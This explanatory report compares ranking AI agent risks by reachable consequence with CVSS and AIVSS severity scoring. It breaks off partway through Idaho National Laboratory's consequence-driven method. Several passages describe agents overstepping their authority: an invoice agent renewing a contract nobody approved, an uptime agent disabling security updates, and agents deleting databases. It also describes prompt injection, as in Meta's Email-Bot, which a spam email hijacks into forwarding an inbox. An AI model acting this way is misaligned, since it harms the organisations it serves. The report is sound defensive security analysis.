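# Ranking AI agent deployment risks by reachable consequence rather than vulnerability severity

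## What does it mean to rank an agent's risks by what it can reach?

To rank an AI agent's risks by reachable consequence, an organisation starts from the harm the agent could do with the access it has, and builds safeguards against the worst outcomes first. Computer security teams usually look up a severity score for each known flaw in their software and fix the highest-scoring flaws first. The two methods can rank the same agent's risks in opposite orders, because an agent can do a great deal of damage through software that has nothing wrong with it.

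### Agents, tools and reach

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. A language model without tools can only produce text, so if it writes a disastrous email, somebody else has to send it.

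In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or steering a drone. Stein collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and estimated their use from download counts. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over those sixteen months. Downloads are a rough measure because they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most action tools are for medium-stakes tasks like file editing, but Stein finds that use of tools that move money is growing fast.

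Many tools also need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. In Stein's Google Drive example, ChatGPT can reach a user's files if the user turns on a dedicated Drive tool, supplies a browser and the Google login, or supplies a way to run code and an access token. Because such different sets of tools can reach the same files, a list of tool names is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

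A better guide is the agent's reach, meaning everything it could read, change or send with its tools, permissions and credentials, used alone or in combination. Combinations matter because an agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send information out, for example by email. A reachable consequence is a harmful outcome, such as that leak, that some sequence of actions within the agent's reach would produce.

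OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses "reachable surface" to mean much the same as reach. It also defines the "maximum completed effect" as the worst thing the agent can finish before an independent decision is required. An agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, and waits for a person to press send, has broad reach but a smaller maximum completed effect. OpenAI cautions that approving the email does not undo the reading of the records, and that the data might still get out along another path the company permits.

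### Misled agents and mistaken agents

An attacker can cause harm through prompt injection, which means planting text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, that reads a user's inbox and answers messages. An attacker sends the user a spam email with an instruction to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them. Email-Bot reads the spam as part of its job and sends the attacker everything, so the attacker never has to break into any system. Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models, and OpenAI's August 2026 guide still advises companies to treat whatever an agent retrieves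 as untrusted.

Harm can also occur without anyone intending it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoices depend on the subscription, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so every check passes, but the company is about to enter a contract that no one authorised. OpenAI concludes that a credential gives access to a system without authorising every action the system allows. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other national agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar case. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. Both cases are hypothetical, but Stein cites agents in live use that deleted working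 databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake.

A defence against attackers may do nothing about mistakes. Meta's rule limits what a hijacked agent can do, but Meta cautions against treating it as sufficient protection against an agent's own errors. The main attraction of starting from reach is that limits on reach hold whatever the cause. If an agent has no way to delete the records, neither an attacker's planted instruction nor a misread task can make it delete them.

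The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further, stating that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. That seems a little too strong, because an agent that reads the open web, where anyone can plant an instruction, is riskier than one with the same privileges that reads only internal documents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, separates how an agent can be attacked from how much harm can result. The agent's memory, its tools and the trust placed in inputs create more ways to attack it, while the sensitivity of its access and the actions it can take determine how bad the results can be. A single tool can affect both, as when a web browser lets hostile text in and private data out.

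### Vulnerability, severity, likelihood, consequence

People who discuss security often use these four words interchangeably, which makes the disagreement between the two rankings hard to follow.

A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a system that someone could exploit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more broadly in its glossary, where it also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. Under that definition, an agent with far too much access would itself be a vulnerability. But the public catalogue that most security teams work from, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, contains flaws in particular products, so it has no entries for one company giving one agent too many permissions.

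Severity is how bad a flaw is, taken by itself. Severity scores usually run from 0 to 10, and the standard one is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. NIST, which runs the US national database of these flaws, states on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, either because someone exploits a flaw or because the agent makes a mistake. It can be very low even when severity is high. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, as Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

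Consequence is the harm to people, money, data or operations when something goes wrong. It depends on where the flaw is and what it gives access to. A faulty program has the same severity on a spare test laptop as on the payroll server, but the consequence is greater on the server.

The definitions of risk that NIST collects combine the impact of an event with its likelihood. A severity score alone doesn't measure the likelihood or the impact on a particular organisation. Teams use it as a stand-in for both because it is public, easy to use and already available.

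### Two rankings of the same agent

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent with two components. The first is a small program that resizes pictures for the help pages. Anyone who uploads a specially made picture can run their own code inside it, a flaw with a published severity score of 9.8 out of 10. But the company runs the program in a sealed compartment with no network connection and no credentials, and wipes the compartment after every picture. The agent passes pictures in and never reads anything back.

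The second component is a database tool that correctly runs whatever command the agent composes. Security researchers have reviewed its code and found no flaws. Its login can delete the company's customer records and the backups, because the engineer who set it up was in a hurry and gave it full access.

Severity scoring puts the picture program at the top of the list, probably with a deadline. The database tool isn't on the list at all, because it has no flaw to score. A careful team could lower the picture program's 9.8 once it knew about the sealed compartment, but adjusting scores would not add the database tool to the list.

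Ranking by reachable consequence reverses this order. An attacker can spoil some pictures through the picture program, but the agent can destroy every customer record through the database tool, and one planted email or misread request would be enough to cause that. So the database tool comes first, and the picture program can wait for the next routine update.

The example depends on the picture program being sealed off in both directions. If the agent read text back from the program, an attacker who controlled the program could return instructions along with the results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about this kind of two-way connection, in which a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The flaw would then open a path to the database tool, and the picture program would move up the second list as well. Ranking components by consequence therefore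 requires finding out what connects to each one.

### Why the order matters

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful outcome impossible, less likely or less damaging. For the database tool, the company could take away the permission to delete, which makes the loss impossible by that route. It could require a person to approve each deletion, which makes the loss less likely. Or it could keep a copy of the records somewhere the agent's login does not work, which makes the loss less damaging. But engineers have to build and maintain these safeguards, approvals slow the work down, and OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards less governed alternatives.

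No company can afford every safeguard at once, so the order matters, and the list of flaws to address has grown very quickly. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in November that the year's count of published flaws had passed 100,000. Counts differ a little by source, but Cornelißen gives 48,150 for all of 2025, so the total has about doubled with weeks of the year left. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported for The Record that Google's researchers saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The researchers also counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, a much smaller increase than in disclosures.

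NIST once aimed to analyse every flaw in the national database, adding details such as a severity score. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff fell behind even though they analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. So in April, NIST (2026) announced that it would analyse only flaws that meet certain criteria and label the rest "lowest priority". It admits that the criteria may miss some flaws with a high impact. A company with a handful of security engineers also has to choose, and whatever it ranks low goes unprotected for months or permanently. In the invented company, a team that followed severity scores would spend its week on the picture program and leave the agent with permission to delete everything.

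### Where the idea comes from

An industrial control system is the set of computers and devices that run a physical process such as power generation, a pipeline or water treatment. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrote in an early paper that designers built these systems to meet engineering requirements rather than security requirements. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that after years of finding and closing flaws in energy systems, researchers at the laboratory concluded that patching every flaw was "an impossible task" and that a skilled attacker who chose a target would get in. They then focused on the outcomes a utility could not accept, such as a large part of its customers losing power for more than two days, and looked for engineering changes that would prevent or lessen those outcomes even if an attacker got in.

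If prompt injection has no reliable fix, and agents also make mistakes without being attacked, an organisation should plan for its agent doing the wrong thing, much as the utility plans for an attacker getting in. But an agent's reach can change overnight, unlike the physical layout of a power station. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data.

Current advice already leans towards ranking by consequences, but it differs on what else to count. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs includes "Prioritize by potential impact", judged by what the agent can affect, what it can finish without another decision, and how hard the effects are to reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want organisations to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility, but they add likelihood. Leaving out likelihood makes the ranking simpler,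 but an organisation can then spend its budget on preventing a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen instead of a moderate loss that happens every week.

Another argument for keeping severity scores is that any account of what an agent can reach assumes that the barriers around it work, and those barriers are mostly software. A flaw in the sealed compartment around the picture program would change what an attacker could reach from there, and severity scoring is one of the ordinary ways a team learns that such a flaw needs attention. It is therefore an open question whether an organisation that ranks its agents' risks by reachable consequence can stop ranking flaws by severity, or needs both lists, using the first to decide where to look and the second to decide what to fix there.

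## How does severity scoring rank a flaw, and what happens when it is applied to agents?

To produce a severity score such as the picture program's 9.8, an analyst fills out a short multiple-choice form about the flaw, and a published procedure turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. The basic form has no questions about any particular company, so a flaw gets the same score on a spare test laptop as on the payroll server.

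The standard form of severity scoring is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security incident response teams, describes the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that version 4.0 is not yet widely adopted. Much of the research on how well CVSS works is about version 3.

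### How CVSS 4.0 turns answers into a number

The basic form has eleven questions. Five are about how hard the flaw is to exploit, and six are about the damage.

| Question | Possible answers, most severe first |
|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network; on a neighbouring network; on the machine itself; physically present |
| Must the attacker get past built-in security measures? | No; yes |
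| Does the attack depend on conditions such as a lucky moment? | No; yes |
| What privileges must the attacker already have? | None; low; high |
| Must another person take part? | No; passively; actively |
| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability does the vulnerable system lose? (three questions) | High; low; none |
| How much of each do subsequent systems lose? (three questions) | High; low; none |

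A system loses confidentiality when the attacker can read its data, integrity when the attacker can change the data, and availability when it stops working for its users.

The vulnerable system is the one with the flaw, plus anything that serves only that system. In FIRST's example, a smart speaker and a database that only the speaker uses count as one system. Subsequent systems are any others the attack harms. For an agent, these could be the mailbox, payroll or customer records it can log in to, so the form does record reach, but only as none, low or high. A "high" rating covers the loss of two hundred customers' records as well as the loss of two hundred million.

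Analysts also count only what the attacker gains by exploiting the flaw. If an attacker could already read a system's files and uses a flaw to change them, analysts score only the ability to change them. So the permissions an agent holds by design don't raise any score until somebody finds a flaw that lets an attacker use them.

Version 3 fed the answers into an equation. For version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers, including the optional ones, into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them, which produced an order from least to most severe. Experts then divided that order into severity bands to match version 3: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. FIRST gave each group a score within its band, and a small adjustment separates the combinations within a group.

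### Adding what the company knows

The published base score describes a reasonable worst case. FIRST recommends that the organisation running the software then adjust that score for its own situation. The organisation can record whether attackers are already using the flaw, and if it leaves that blank, the calculation proceeds as if they were. It can also rate how much it needs the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and override any base metric that doesn't fit its own set-up.

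The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from FIRST's CVSS SIG, which maintains the standard, gives worked examples. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of one device has a base score of 9.3. If the device sits behind a firewall, the score falls to 8.7. Adding an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack lowers it to 7.7. If the device also runs only part of the time, the score stays at 7.7, because the 270 groups treat attacks that face one or both of the last two obstacles the same.

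For the picture program in its sealed compartment, the answers to lower would be the ones about impact.

Physical injury can change the score only if the organisation running the system enters a special value, Safety, for the integrity or availability of subsequent systems. It can do this when exploiting the flaw could predictably cause at least one major injury. Safety ranks above high, but the value is the same whether the flaw could break one person's back or kill a hundred people. Because only that organisation can enter it, the base score that everybody else reads never includes it.

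Vendors can attach other information, including whether a system recovers by itself after an attack, needs an operator, or can't recover at all, but this doesn't affect the score. Recoverability is close to the reversibility that OpenAI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre want organisations to consider for agents. FIRST, which owns CVSS, also places monetary losses, the number of customers affected and threats to life or property "outside the scope of CVSS", and expects organisations to weigh them separately. So a company that ranks its risks by base score alone is using CVSS against FIRST's advice.

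### What CVSS is good for

The best argument for CVSS is that scoring a flaw takes little effort. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use version 3.1 and found that an assessment takes about five minutes on average. Once one organisation has scored a flaw, everyone else can reuse the score. Each score also comes with the answers that produced it, so a reader who disagrees can see which answer to dispute.

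The method can also handle very large numbers of flaws. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) examined 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and the end of 2025 and found that 31,618 had a usable CVSS score within thirty days, as did 13,934 of 15,141 from the first quarter of 2026. No company could study the consequences of thirty thousand flaws in its own systems that quickly.

A shared number is useful even when it is rough, because people can build routines on it. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of security risks in add-ons for AI agents, reports CVSS scores next to its own measure partly because security teams already use CVSS in repair tickets, deadlines and release rules. In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, about 85% of respondents found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still thought it useful.

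### Formula, scorers and the curl flaw

Wunder and colleagues report that Spring and others criticized the base score equation in 2018 for having no empirical or theoretical justification. Version 4.0 partly addresses this criticism because its ordering now comes from expert comparisons. But the experts judged severity on paper, so their comparisons don't measure the damage that flaws have done.

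The scores still only rank flaws by severity. FIRST fitted the groups into bands whose limits it had already set, so a half-point gap may not mean the same thing across the scale. Adding or multiplying CVSS scores treats them as measured quantities, but a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4, and the average of the two scores has no clear meaning.

People score the same flaw differently from each other, and their own scores change over time. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, participants gave inconsistent answers for some of the most common kinds of flaw, especially on where the attacker must be, whether another person must take part, and whether the damage spreads to other systems. Nine months later, 59 of them volunteered to score the same flaws again, and 68% gave at least one a different severity rating. Experience and knowledge of the rules explained less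 of the inconsistency than the wording of the questions did. Version 4.0 kept the first two questions but replaced the one about spreading damage with the separate set of impacts on subsequent systems, which may help.

Scorers can disagree by much more than a point or two. Curl is a program and software library for moving data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations by its maintainers' count. The project refuses to use CVSS and instead rates its flaws as low, medium, high or critical. Late in 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which fills in missing scores, gave a curl flaw a 9.1 (Critical). Curl's own security team had rated it low because an attack required unusual circumstances. One of the maintainers, who describes the case in *CVSS is dead to us*, asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or less, having obtained 5.3 from the CVSS calculator.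 Within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4, without explanation.

The number had already set off news reports before it was changed, though a generous reading is that the system corrected a mistake in an afternoon. The maintainer also describes companies whose contracts require them to deal with high-scoring flaws within a fixed number of days. The maintainer's underlying objection is that a single number can't describe a flaw in software that runs in so many different places, and that each user should score it for their own case. FIRST would agree that users should do their own scoring, since that is what its optional answers are for, but the two disagree about whether anyone should publish the first number at all.

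### Severity and actual attacks

Severity scores are only moderately good at identifying the flaws that attackers go on to use. Martinuz and Ceravolo considered a hypothetical team that could review 5% of new flaws thirty days after publication, which came to 1,919 flaws for 2025. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 2025 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Ranking by CVSS version 3 score caught 5 of those 40, better than the roughly 2 expected from random choice. Ranking by EPSS, a published estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within thirty days, caught 16.

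Publication date, the tie-breaking rule, decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places in that ranking because so many flaws shared a score of 9.8. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9 of the 40. In the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but these are too few cases to conclude much. CISA's list also leaves out attacks that nobody has documented.

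Other evidence is mixed. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* cites a finding that the part of the CVSS score that measures ease of exploitation had a precision of at most about 0.19 in versions 2 and 3, meaning that more than 80% of the flaws it marked as likely targets were never exploited. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws. The four agreed poorly, but CVSS tended to give higher scores to the flaws that attackers had exploited. This counts in favour of CVSS, though *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* points out that only 13 of the 600 flaws were on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

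CVSS SIG can fairly reply that critics keep testing the base score alone. The base score assumes that a working exploit exists, although only 3 to 5% of published flaws have a known one. Recording which flaws lack an exploit would lower most scores and break up many of the ties. The guide suggests automating the adjustments with databases of known exploits and a company's own equipment records. This is good advice, but much of the appeal of CVSS was that somebody else had already done the work, and the advice moves work back to each company.

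### Fewer scores from the national database

Since 15 April 2026, the US government has done less of that work. NIST used to score the severity of every flaw in the National Vulnerability Database itself, even when the organisation that reported the flaw had already supplied a score. It now routinely keeps the reporter's score without adding its own. Users must email NIST to request a score for any flaw it now labels lowest priority. NIST also took its backlog of unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 off its schedule.

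According to ITPro, NIST prioritises flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it intends to analyse within one business day, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that an executive order defines as critical. NIST did not estimate what share of flaws will go without its score, but it is probably large. A connector that a small firm writes for AI agents would likely fall outside every priority group until somebody used it in an attack.

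The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because outside scores already accounted for most of the exploited flaws that CVSS caught. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed every score that didn't come from the national database, the number caught fell from 5 to 1 in the 2025 group and from 4 to 0 in the 2026 group. But relying more on many different scorers makes their disagreements matter more. One flaw in the study had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider a week after publication, which put it on the list of flaws to examine. By day thirty the national database had scored it 8.8, and it dropped off the list. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026.

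### Scoring agents with CVSS alone

A more basic reason CVSS fits agents badly is that its questions are about faulty code. *SkillVetBench* applied version 4.0 to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. A language model answered the CVSS questions, and the standard procedure calculated the score. None of the questions covered how easily planted text could hijack a skill, or the added danger when one skill feeds another. Data exposure scored 1.84 and supply-chain risk 2.30, both in the Low band, while the benchmark's own scale rated both as suspicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that CVSS misses hijacking by instructions and the danger of combining capabilities.

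This evidence is only suggestive. *SkillVetBench* compares CVSS with its own scale, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove which is right. But the gap it describes is clearly visible on the CVSS scoring form. An analyst who scores skills one at a time never considers what an agent could do with several of them together.

### How AIVSS adjusts the score

OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes guidance on software security, designed AIVSS to close this gap. AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities amplify an ordinary flaw. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw is catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

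AIVSS version 0.8, from 2026, adds an uplift to the CVSS 4.0 score. To find the uplift, the analyst scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Scores 0 when | Scores 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no outside tools, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Only structured inputs control it | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
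| Context | It takes no account of its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary a lot and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Logs show how it reached each decision | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it works |
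| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Its set-up never changes | It can alter its tools, or write and run code |

Two further numbers go into the calculation. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, on the grounds that attacks on agents often consist of ordinary sentences and need little work to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The formula is then:

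uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

One of OWASP's ten worked examples is an agent that runs a city's water treatment plant. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds the agent false readings, and the agent shuts off the city's water and starts an automatic decontamination. The CVSS score is 6.9, which is Medium, partly because the attacker needs a highly trusted machine on the local network. The ten factors add up to 7.5. The gap between 6.9 and 10 is 3.1 points, and multiplying it by 0.75 and 0.97 adds about 2.26 to the score, for a total of 9.16. With no mitigation, this rounds to 9.2, which is Critical.

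AIVSS works as OWASP intended here. A flaw that can shut off a city's water seems much closer to Critical than Medium, and a team that sorted by CVSS alone could easily have put off fixing it until next month.

### Does the formula change the order?

The ten examples give a fair idea of how the scores behave.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over the agent that directs other agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
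| Misuse of an agent's tools to infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Poisoned software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Leftover administrator credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Failure that spreads between agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Deepfake extortion of a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| City water shut-off | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
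| Poisoned memory of a publicity agent | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Slow manipulation of an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

All ten examples score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are Critical. OWASP tells analysts to treat scores within a band as equal, so a team with all ten problems would have seven tied for first priority. Martinuz and Ceravolo found the same crowding at the top with CVSS.

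The order barely changes either. Only one pair swaps places in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP states that amplification can "significantly reshuffle the rank order of findings". The failure that spreads between agents overtakes the deepfake extortion, but both are Critical, so the swap makes no difference under OWASP's rule.

The water plant scores 9.2, just below the 9.3 for the extortion of one executive. Officially the two are tied, because both scores are in the same band. But a method that can't separate a city without water from the blackmail of one person is of little help in deciding what to protect first. Both examples have a factor sum of 7.5, so the difference comes entirely from their CVSS scores, which are 6.9 for the water plant and 7.4 for the extortion.

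Some algebra shows why. With a factor sum of 7.5, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the formula simplifies to:

AIVSS = 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS

If a company scores the ten factors once for its agent and uses them for every flaw it finds there, AIVSS ranks the flaws in the same order as CVSS, apart from ties created by rounding. The gaps between scores shrink to roughly a quarter of their former size. Even the mildest flaw gets at least 7.3, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more becomes Critical. The order stays the same for any factor sum, as long as the factors, the multiplier and the mitigation are equal for all the flaws. The uplift can still be useful for comparing one agent with another, but it adds nothing to CVSS for deciding which of one agent's flaws to fix first.

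The city's water also counts for so little because none of the ten factors measures how bad the outcome would be. Only the impact answers in CVSS do that, and OWASP's water example uses "none" for all three kinds of damage to subsequent systems. This is defensible if the pumps are treated as part of the vulnerable system, but the people without water still aren't counted anywhere, and the one CVSS value that could count injuries to them isn't available in a base score.

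The scores also depend heavily on choices that OWASP could have made differently. *Beyond the Mandate* used an earlier version, 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. With that formula, the water plant's 6.9 and 7.5 give 7.0 instead of 9.2. Both versions do arithmetic on CVSS scores as if they were quantities. OWASP warns readers not to average AIVSS scores because they are not quantities, but its later formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder.

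OWASP limits how much mitigation can lower a score. The mitigation factor never goes below 0.67, so even the best safeguards can reduce the water plant's score only to 6.1. OWASP says it set this minimum because agents behave in ways no tested safeguard can fully anticipate, and it calls the figure provisional. This caution is sensible for a filter that tries to catch malicious instructions, but it makes less sense for a mechanical valve, which would get the same 0.67 even though it keeps the water running whatever the agent does.

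### What defenders of AIVSS can say

The algebra assumes that every flaw gets the same factors, but an analyst can set them separately for each flaw. OWASP describes the uplift as specific to each vulnerability. In its example about missing logs, the language factor gets a 0 because the cause is a coding fault unrelated to prompts. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, also scores each threat separately. It counts non-determinism only where a decision by the language model helps the attack succeed. Reusing an old payment authorisation gets a 6.3 with one agent and a 6.7 when several agents could use the authorisation at the same time.

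Under this scoring, a flaw with a lower CVSS score can rank above one with a higher score, and a small difference in judgment may be enough to change the order. OWASP gave the water plant 0.5 for language because the agent receives its goals in plain language but works with structured control systems. If another analyst gave it a 1, the water plant would tie with the deepfake extortion at 9.3. People who rate the same flaw differently nine months apart will surely differ over half-points like this.

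Defenders can also say a company that removes a danger entirely should revise its CVSS answers rather than rely on the mitigation factor. They are right, and this answers part of the objection about the valve. If the agent can no longer affect the water supply, the answer for lost availability falls, which lowers the base score. But the uplift then makes up much of the difference. Suppose the water agent could only read its sensors and not control a pump, so that tools and autonomy both dropped to 0, and its CVSS score fell from 6.9 to 2.1. Its AIVSS score would still be 6.3, near the top of the Medium band.

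Where the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises companies to constrain the agent by giving it less autonomy, fewer tools, shorter memory and more human oversight. It says that patching the flaw alone will not materially reduce the risk. Ranking by reachable consequence would lead to very similar advice. Among the ten examples, though, only the slow manipulation of an assistant's goal has an uplift larger than its CVSS score, at 5.0 against 2.1. OWASP also gives this advice for the poisoned memory, although its uplift of 3.1 is smaller than its CVSS score of 5.8. The water plant has an uplift of 2.3 and a CVSS score of 6.9, so a company that followed the rule closely might look for a patch when it would do better to remove the agent's control of the valve.

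AIVSS also needs a flaw to score. In the invented company, an analyst could add the database tool to the list by treating prompt injection as the flaw and lost customer records as the damage, and the score would probably be high. The analyst would first have to check what the tool's login can delete. And if the agent deletes the records because it misread an ordinary request, there is no attacker, so the questions about where the attacker must be and what privileges they need have no answer.

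## How do control system engineers work backward from an unacceptable outcome?

Control system engineers start by listing the losses their organisation could not accept. Then they work out what an attacker would have to do to cause each loss, and change the plant so that those steps no longer lead to it. Idaho National Laboratory's four-phase version of this method is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). Because CCE starts from losses, it can also handle the support agent's database tool, which has no flaw to score.

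### An earlier attempt to adapt CVSS

The laboratory had earlier tried to get consequences into CVSS itself. Idaho National Laboratory's *Concept for Cyber-Physical Consequence Process* (2015), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, kept the equations of CVSS version 2.0 but redefined the optional answers about a user's environment to suit power grids. Two of those answers had a large effect on the result. Collateral damage potential, from 0 to 0.5, rates how much harm an attack could do. Target distribution, from 0 to 1, rates how common the faulty product is. The last step of the calculation was:

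final score = (T + (10 − T) × collateral damage) × target distribution

T is the score after the analyst accounts for everything else, such as whether a patch exists. The researchers tried the method on three flaws.

| Flaw in | Base score | Collateral damage | Target distribution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmable controller | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| An operator's control screen | 9.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
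| A substation communications server | 7.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 5.3 |

An attacker who exploited the flaw in the control screen could run a power station's generator however they chose, so the researchers gave the flaw the highest damage rating. It still ranked last because they multiplied its score by 0.25, assuming that few stations used this screen when many vendors sell similar ones. If every station had used it, the flaw would have scored 8.7.

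The discount is reasonable for a government department concerned with the whole grid. A station that owns one of these screens would have to redo the calculation, because its generator is in the same danger no matter how few other stations bought the product. The method also scored flaws one at a time. The report noted that most malware exploits several flaws, but left chains of flaws for later work.

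### Assuming the attacker is already inside

In *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a team starts by assuming that the adversary already has physical and electronic access to the systems, including all credentials. The team also assumes that the adversary understands the equipment and the process well enough to do damage, and has the tools and engineering expertise to do it. *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (Bochman and Freeman) adds the assumptions that nobody has noticed the intruders and that they are preparing to use functions meant only for trusted operators.

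Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), a training case that draws on the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, describes how the attackers used deceptive emails to get into the business networks of three power distribution companies. They stole logins, connected to the control systems through the companies' own remote access, and opened circuit breakers with the control software's normal functions. The attack involved about 53 substations, and field crews restored power in less than four hours by working the equipment by hand. Patching the control software would not have stopped the attackers from opening the breakers, because the software was designed to let its users do that.

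Assuming that attackers have access may not be reasonable for every kind of loss, but it keeps a team from ruling out an outcome because "nobody could get in". In an early outline of CCE, Idaho National Laboratory argued that plant designers had relied on keeping digital systems separate from attackers, and that no method of separation can last. The laboratory still expects companies to do routine security work first, since that is enough to repel untargeted attacks, and to use CCE against attackers who target them specifically.

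### Phase 1: deciding which outcomes are unacceptable

According to Idaho National Laboratory (2021), a team from the laboratory works with the company's staff in short video meetings and multi-day sessions at the site. The company has to send engineers as well as security specialists, because a security specialist may not know what would wreck a turbine.

The team first agrees on an objective, which is the amount of damage that would count as unacceptable. This can be measured in dollars, hours of outage or lost generating capacity. Freeman and colleagues want the objective to reflect both what an adversary would hope to achieve and what the company knows it could not withstand. The team then limits the scope to systems it can examine. A utility might leave out its water supply, for example, because someone else runs it.

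The boundary condition combines the objective and the scope. In the laboratory's example, it is an outage that is tied to the transmission lines, substations or connected systems and costs more than one million dollars to repair or recover from.

The team then lists events that would cross the line. The list should include human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters, because an attacker might be able to cause the same damage on purpose. Freeman and colleagues suggest looking for places where everything depends on one supply, such as the gas pipeline that feeds a power station, and for devices the company has installed in large numbers. Using one model of controller in all its substations simplifies work for a utility's field crews, but an attack on that model could leave them more equipment to replace than they can handle. Automatic systems are another target, because an attacker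 can make them do the damage by feeding them false readings.

The team strikes out every event that nobody could cause through computers, and scores the rest.

### Scoring the outcomes

There are six criteria. The weights and limits below are the laboratory's examples for an electric utility, and it expects each company to set its own.

| Criterion | Weight | Low (1) | Medium (3) | High (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
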